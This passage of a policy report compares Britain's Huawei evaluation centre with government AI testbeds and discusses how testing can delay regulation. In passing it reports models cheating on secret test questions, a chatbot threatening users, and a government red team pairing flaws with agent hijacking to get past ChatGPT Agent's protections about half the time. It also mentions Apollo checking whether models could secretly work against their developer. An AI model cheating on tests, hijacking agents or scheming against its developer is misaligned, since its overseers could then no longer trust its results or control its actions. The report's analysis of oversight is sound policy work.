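In January 2020, the government let operators keep using Huawei equipment under restrictions, one of which depended on the centre continuing its work. In May, the United States tightened its export rules for foreign products made with American technology. On 14 July, ministers announced that operators would have to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, and the NCSC advised them to stop buying certain Huawei products.

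American sanctions clearly triggered the change. The board published no new findings between January and July, and in its next report, in September, it said it had no input into the decisions.

The test results still mattered because the NCSC's technical objection was about testing. According to the 2021 report, the NCSC feared that the American rules would leave it and the centre unable to give sufficient assurance about some products. Huawei had already begun replacing American components in 2019, and the centre's first look at the modified products suggested that it would need to work more on hardware. The board had also warned in 2019 that Huawei's methods were so inconsistent that it was unsafe to assume findings about one product applied to another. The NCSC might have found the redesigned equipment easier to accept if Huawei had been able to show exactly what had changed in each product.

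Ministers may have had other reasons. American officials had been raising concerns about Huawei for years, and the law firm Skadden (2019) wrote that the 2019 report strengthened their case. The board's account covers only the technical reasoning, so it does not show how much weight ministers gave to relations with Washington.

### Did the centre delay stronger action?

The best evidence of delay comes from the years before 2018. Three times, the board called the risks sufficiently mitigated, although the centre had been unable since 2011 to show that it was examining the right code. Meanwhile, Huawei had won contracts with most of Britain's large operators, which meant that removing its equipment would take longer and cost more. The centre also couldn't block a purchase. One operator installed a Huawei text-message system despite problems in the centre's evaluation, and by the 2018 report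 it had still not upgraded to a version the centre could assess.

The NCSC also defended the arrangement in 2019 and 2020 by saying that the discovery of serious defects showed the model "working properly", which made the arrangement hard to criticise. The testing was working, but the purpose of the arrangement was to keep the risk acceptable, and by then the board could no longer fully assure ministers that it did.

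There is better evidence that the centre informed action from 2018 onwards. Operators received hundreds of specific warnings, and the NCSC learned enough about the equipment to direct repairs itself in an emergency. Skadden described the 2019 report as the most detailed public statement of concern about Huawei's security by any national government. In November 2021 Parliament passed a new telecoms security law, which the NCSC had expected to deal with the kinds of weakness the centre had found. The centre's knowledge remained useful after the decision because operators needed years to remove the equipment.

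Britain also probably would not have acted sooner without a centre. Before it existed, officials had decided against intervening and had not even told ministers. The centre probably contributed to some delay before 2018 and did more to inform action afterwards. The board's reassuring verdicts contributed more to the early delay than the testing did. The government could have reduced that delay by deciding in advance how it would respond to a bad result. For example, it could have said that operators could not buy new Huawei products if the centre had failed to match the products' code within two years.

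### Lessons for an AI testbed

Huawei funded the centre and employed its staff, yet those staff produced the evidence for the oversight board's harshest findings. That is a better sign of their independence than Ernst & Young's annual audits, which found no major concerns but did not cover the quality of the testing or whether the arrangement was sensible.

Huawei had more influence over what the centre could test. It withheld the platform code, the shared software beneath its products, until March 2012, and part of the other source code for years after that. In 2020, it delivered six of nine hardware requests late, though the board found this did no harm. The same year, a contractual dispute limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The centre also had difficulty obtaining testing tools after the United States put Huawei's British company on its sanctions list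 in 2019, and Huawei had to move the centre into a separate company.

An AI developer could pay for a testbed through a compulsory fee while the state owned it and employed the staff. The British government's main argument against this arrangement was that outsiders would get less access, but a law can require a developer to give outsiders the same access as its employees, as the EU's July regulation does.

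The board also showed that a security agency can publish serious findings about a supplier. All its members, including Huawei's, agreed to each report, and the board never needed a secret annex. The reports described types of flaw and gave figures without explaining how to carry out an attack. They also reached operators that had no seat on the board. But the public could not compare Huawei with its rivals, because no similar centre tested their equipment. Huawei used this to its advantage in 2019, when an executive told the South China Morning Post that the company had opened its source code and hoped other suppliers would do the same. An AI testbed should publish comparable results for every leading developer.

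Matching the tested version to the deployed one is simpler for an AI model in one respect. A model's weights are stored in files, and a tester can calculate a short digital fingerprint of those files that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one number. An inspector could later check whether the files on the developer's servers have the same fingerprint. But a developer may serve customers a compressed copy, which would have a different fingerprint even if it behaved almost identically. The system's hidden instructions, filters and tools can also change while the weights stay the same.

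A regulator would therefore need a record of every component it tested and the right to inspect the servers without warning. To check that customers are using the model it inspected, it could send identical prompts to the public service and its own copy, then compare the probabilities each assigns to the next word. It should do this soon after each significant update. The centre aimed to evaluate each relevant Huawei product at least once every two years, but an AI developer would probably replace its model several times in that period.

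## How testing can displace other action, and how to prevent it

Britain's Huawei oversight board judged three times that the risks from the company's equipment were sufficiently mitigated, although the evaluation centre could not yet confirm that it was examining the right code. AI testing could displace stronger action in a similar way. A government may put off legislation until it has more results, or treat a passed test as proof of safety. A testbed may also use up experts, money and model access that others need, or give developers an excuse to do less testing themselves. The evidence for delay and false reassurance is much better than the evidence for the other two problems.

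### Waiting for more evidence

A government that doesn't know what to regulate can build a testbed and promise to make rules later. In 2023, the UK government called understanding advanced AI "the first step" and said the results would inform its regulatory framework. Testing first makes sense if somebody decides how much understanding is enough. Otherwise ministers can always point to another model that needs testing, and so avoid a fight with industry without ever refusing to legislate. Three years later, Britain has a respected testing institute but no law that obliges developers to cooperate with it.

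Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, criticise people who want strong evidence before any demanding regulation. Their examples include Gavin Newsom, the California governor who vetoed an AI safety bill, and 17 researchers who wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments commit to strict policies. Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure. A good safety record can mislead them too, since the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

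They compare calls for more AI research with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. They also point out that five of the 17 researchers had company ties that their article did not disclose. The complaint about disclosure is fair, but the researchers could still be right.

The most useful part of *Pitfalls* is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, and process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label is a process rule. Casper and colleagues concede that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require labels sooner, because labels supply the missing information. *Pitfalls* lists 15 process policies. The first is a government institute that evaluates AI, and others include registering frontier models,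 reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

One comparison covered which of 15 policies, including a testing institute, seven jurisdictions had in February 2025. Britain, Canada and the United States each had a testing institute but had enacted none of the other 14 policies. The EU had its AI Office and fully met eight of the others, so having a testing body doesn't stop a government from regulating. The three countries may have set up institutes because they were already reluctant to regulate.

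The strongest reply to *Pitfalls* is that rules written without good measurement may target the wrong thing. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the same example as Caputo, reasoning models. These models were clearly at the frontier, but many thresholds written before they appeared would not have covered them. Casper and colleagues answer that a badly placed registration threshold gives some companies a little unnecessary paperwork. That answer applies when a threshold covers too many models, but in Ball's example the thresholds cover too few.

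Some process rules also need better definitions than now exist. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Ball's own solution is to regulate companies instead of models, so that the rules cover everything a frontier developer builds, including models it uses only internally. Legislators could pass company-level rules on registration, record-keeping and whistleblower protection now, but they have better reason to wait for measurements before banning particular abilities.

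Testing could also displace existing laws. Under the plan Khan analysed, which OpenAI published in June 2026, Congress would require the NIST centre to evaluate the most capable models and would override state laws on the same risks. California's law is already in force, but there is no accepted way to measure some of the dangers the centre would test for, such as loss of control. If Congress overrode state laws before the tests worked, neither would be in place for a time. Congress could avoid this by delaying the override until the centre was ready.

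### Treating a pass as proof

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and a review of the research. It concludes that evaluations alone cannot establish whether a foundation model is safe. The institute's *Safety first?* (2024), published two months earlier, gives three reasons. Developers can train a model on the test questions or choose tests it does well on. They can also change the model after testing. Finally, a model's safety depends partly on the product built from it and the people who use that product, so a test of GPT-4 reveals little about a medical app that runs on it.

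Governments have since made the most progress on the first problem. AISI and the NIST centre both use secret questions, though they now have to deal with models that cheat. The European Commission can demand the version of a model that customers use, but it has not yet announced an evaluation. Governments have made less progress on testing products in use. AISI has studied how chatbots persuade people, but no laboratory test can show how tired hospital staff will use a chatbot's advice.

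*Safety first?* also objects that AISI cannot block a release, and calls evaluation "meaningless" without that power. This goes too far, since OpenAI fixed the biological weapons vulnerabilities that AISI found in GPT-5. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar case, in which the NIST centre found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. The centre's staff combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack and could get past OpenAI's protections about half the time. OpenAI credits these partnerships with real improvements in security. The objection is much stronger when the only safe response is to withhold the model.

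All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* notes that AISI does not designate any system as safe. But a minister who hears only that AISI tested a model and raised no alarm may still conclude that the model is safe.

A reassuring conclusion may also rest on very little testing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Most of the relevant tests could not rule this out because the model had scored too well on them, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Those employees know the work well, but they were judging their own employer's model.

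### Competition for staff, money and access

People who can test frontier models are scarce. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector. When a government hires an experienced evaluator, it takes them from another employer. This does little harm if that employer is an AI developer, as it often has been for AISI. It would do more harm if governments took staff from independent evaluators or from the regulators who would act on the results.

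The objection that testing takes money from regulation is weaker, at least in the United States. *Safety first?* estimates that established safety regulators usually cost more than £100 million a year. The American centre's $10 million is less than a tenth of that, so closing it would not pay for a regulator. AISI's budget is about eight times the American centre's, and a finance minister might be more tempted to treat it as enough spending on AI safety.

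Access could be a tighter limit. Testing groups often share one capped connection to a model, so a government that ran a large evaluation shortly before a release could leave other testers with little time. But the evidence that this happens is circumstantial. It shows that testers compete for the same people and connections, but not that government testing has displaced better work. Developers could help settle the question by publishing how much time and computing power each outside tester received.

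### Free tests and the developer's own duty

If the government tests a model for free, its developer may stop paying a private evaluator or cut its own testing. The evaluator then loses income and experience, and the government's mistakes become harder to catch because fewer others are testing the model.

The evidence suggests that government testing has not displaced private testing, though much of it comes from one developer. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) that METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs had tested its models, as had the British and American institutes. It also describes the NIST centre's work as an addition to its own testing. Governments have given private evaluators work too. Britain partnered with METR when it began testing models, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, and the European Commission pays contractors to build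 its tests. None of this shows how much private testing OpenAI would have commissioned without the free government tests.

Private evaluators' dependence on developers is better documented. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's published account. A government test whose results OpenAI could not edit would have been a useful check on that account.

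A badly written law could also excuse developers from waiting for government tests. Under OpenAI's plan, a developer could release a model "without penalty" if the NIST centre missed its deadline. Khan points out that the requirement would therefore weaken as the centre got busier. If the centre could complete two evaluations a month and developers submitted five models, three would go on sale without a finished government test, and all five developers would have obeyed the law.

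### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment staff. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to narrow the gap between what it knows about its systems and what outsiders know. The six have company computers and office space. Anthropic's employees can talk to them much as they would to a colleague, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The six cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

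METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom banking regulators place inside large banks, although banks can't choose their examiners as Anthropic chose METR.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of one of Anthropic's risk reports and needs the company's approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic also pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators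 has published an open letter against such commercial ties.

OpenAI announced four embedded assessors of its own in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they can talk to |
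| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", but they have much less than that. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such arrangements exist yet,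 that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the work and calls the assessors credible, but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

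Good access is not much use without enough time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside team investigating the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that it had to give much of its analysis to AI agents, which it considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

Embedded evaluators can still see things that most state testers can't, including how a company trains its models and uses them internally. That would have been the right place to look before the Hugging Face break-in. A government could make these arrangements compulsory, choose the evaluators itself and pay them from a levy on developers. AI evaluators don't yet have an independent source of money like the insurers who fund car crash tests.

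### Licensed private regulators

Ball proposes handing more of the work to private regulators, which the government would license and oversee. A developer could choose to join one, and the regulator would certify that the developer met a high standard of care. In return, the developer would get protection from some lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misused its models. Several regulators would compete, and Ball expects them to adapt to new technology faster than a government agency could.

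Competition could also push regulators to be lenient, since developers would choose among them. Ball includes safeguards against this, but the government would have to notice when a regulator had become lax. To do so, the government would probably need its own testbed to check a sample of the certified developers' models.

The legal protection creates a second problem. If a certificate is wrong, people harmed by a misused model may have lost their right to sue the developer because someone else treated a pass as proof of safety. But the protection covers only misuse by customers, so a developer could still be sued if its own agents broke into another company.

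Khan questions whether a new private industry is needed. Governments usually license outside assessors when officials have too much work, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government testers could start sooner and would not depend on fees from the companies they assess. As developers release more versions and use more models internally, a mix of public and private testers may become more practical.

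### Safeguards and their costs

The most direct safeguard is to decide before a test what action each result will trigger. Some developers already do this. According to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*, Anthropic said in March 2025 that it would add security protections before releasing any model that could help a moderately resourced state programme develop chemical or biological weapons. The drawback is that officials must set thresholds before they fully understand the danger, and a badly chosen threshold could delay harmless models or let dangerous ones through.

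Deadlines stop testers from asking for more evidence indefinitely. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, for example, would give the Energy Department 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The drawback is that the recommendation will be based on weaker evidence, and legislators may then ignore it. A law can at least require ministers to respond to it publicly. For tests of individual models, Khan suggests giving the government a short extension if it misses a deadline, instead of letting the developer go ahead. Some of the government's delays would then hold up developers, so the law should limit the number of extensions.

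An end date, such as the seven years in the same bill, forces legislators to decide whether they want something more permanent. But good staff may leave as the date approaches, and long-term comparisons of models would end with the testbed. If legislators do nothing, the country loses its testbed without gaining a law to replace it. It would be better to put the end date on the voluntary agreements with developers and keep the laboratory.

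Separate budgets for testing and enforcement would make it harder for ministers to present a large testing budget as strong regulation. Separating them would also protect enforcement funding as tests become more expensive. The testing and enforcement bodies would duplicate some work and compete for the same few experts, though the enforcement body could pay to use the testing body's laboratory.

If a testbed has to publish its results, the public can see when a government receives a bad result and does nothing. Publication can also help attackers, spoil secret test questions and make developers less willing to volunteer information. METR's agreement with Anthropic is a reasonable compromise that allows narrow redactions and lets the testers criticise them. Officials could apply the same rule to secret government findings.

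Governments should also keep the burden of proof on developers, so that a government test is only one piece of evidence in a case the developer has to make. METR (2026) reviewed such a case, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR criticised the argument and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. This process takes a lot of expert time, and the developer still chooses most of the evidence. The regulator therefore has to be willing to reject a weak case, such as one that depends mainly on a staff survey.

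Finally, a government could reserve its own testing for work that requires secrets or legal powers, such as nuclear questions and surprise inspections, and leave the rest to universities and private evaluators. This would free up scarce government staff and give those evaluators more work. But officials who stopped doing ordinary tests might lose the ability to judge tests done by others, so they should keep repeating a sample of them. Khan also warns that the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to bring secret knowledge into the NIST centre's tests do not yet exist in usable form.

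### One result, with and without an agreed response

Suppose officials consider a model dangerous if it takes over a certain simulated company network in at least 30% of attempts. In a government testbed, a new model succeeds in four of ten attempts. Its developer plans to release it in three weeks.

If nobody has agreed on a response, the developer can reasonably object that the network was unrealistic, that its own filters will stop criminals and that ten attempts are too few. Officials then have to settle these objections while working out who is in charge and what they can ask for. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* quotes Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn as saying that without "hard constraints" companies can easily find reasons to cut safety work short. Officials who want to avoid a dispute could do the same. The model may go on sale while they are still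 talking, or they may panic and restrict it without warning, as the Commerce Department did with Anthropic's Fable 5.

Now suppose the government had published its planned response a year earlier. Three successes in ten attempts lead to 30 more attempts within a week. If at least nine of those succeed, the developer must delay the release until a red team has spent an agreed number of hours failing to get past the model's safeguards. Meanwhile, the government warns hospitals and power companies. A minister can waive the delay, but must publish the reasons. The developer could object to the simulated network when the government designed the test, and it has had a year to improve its safeguards.

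The second round of attempts reduces false alarms. Assume that the attempts are independent. A model that really succeeds only 20% of the time would still have a 32% chance of at least three successes in ten attempts. Its chance of at least nine in 30 is about 13%, so the chance that it triggers the delay is

0.32 × 0.13 ≈ 4%

A model with a true success rate of 50% would trigger the delay about 94% of the time, but one with a true rate of 30% would trigger it only about 35% of the time. Officials should therefore set the trigger somewhat below the success rate that worries them.

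Anthropic's experience shows how such a plan can work and how it can weaken. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the company's first model to trigger a set of protections called ASL-3, after tests found that it might help novices make biological weapons. The company's policy already set out what had to follow. But Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the next level, ASL-4, including tests for early warning signs, by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, and the version in force when it released Opus 4 had general thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests. The company said the 2023 policy was outdated.

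A government could also be tempted to move a threshold when a popular model is about to cross it. The law could require public notice of any change and apply the old threshold to models already under review.
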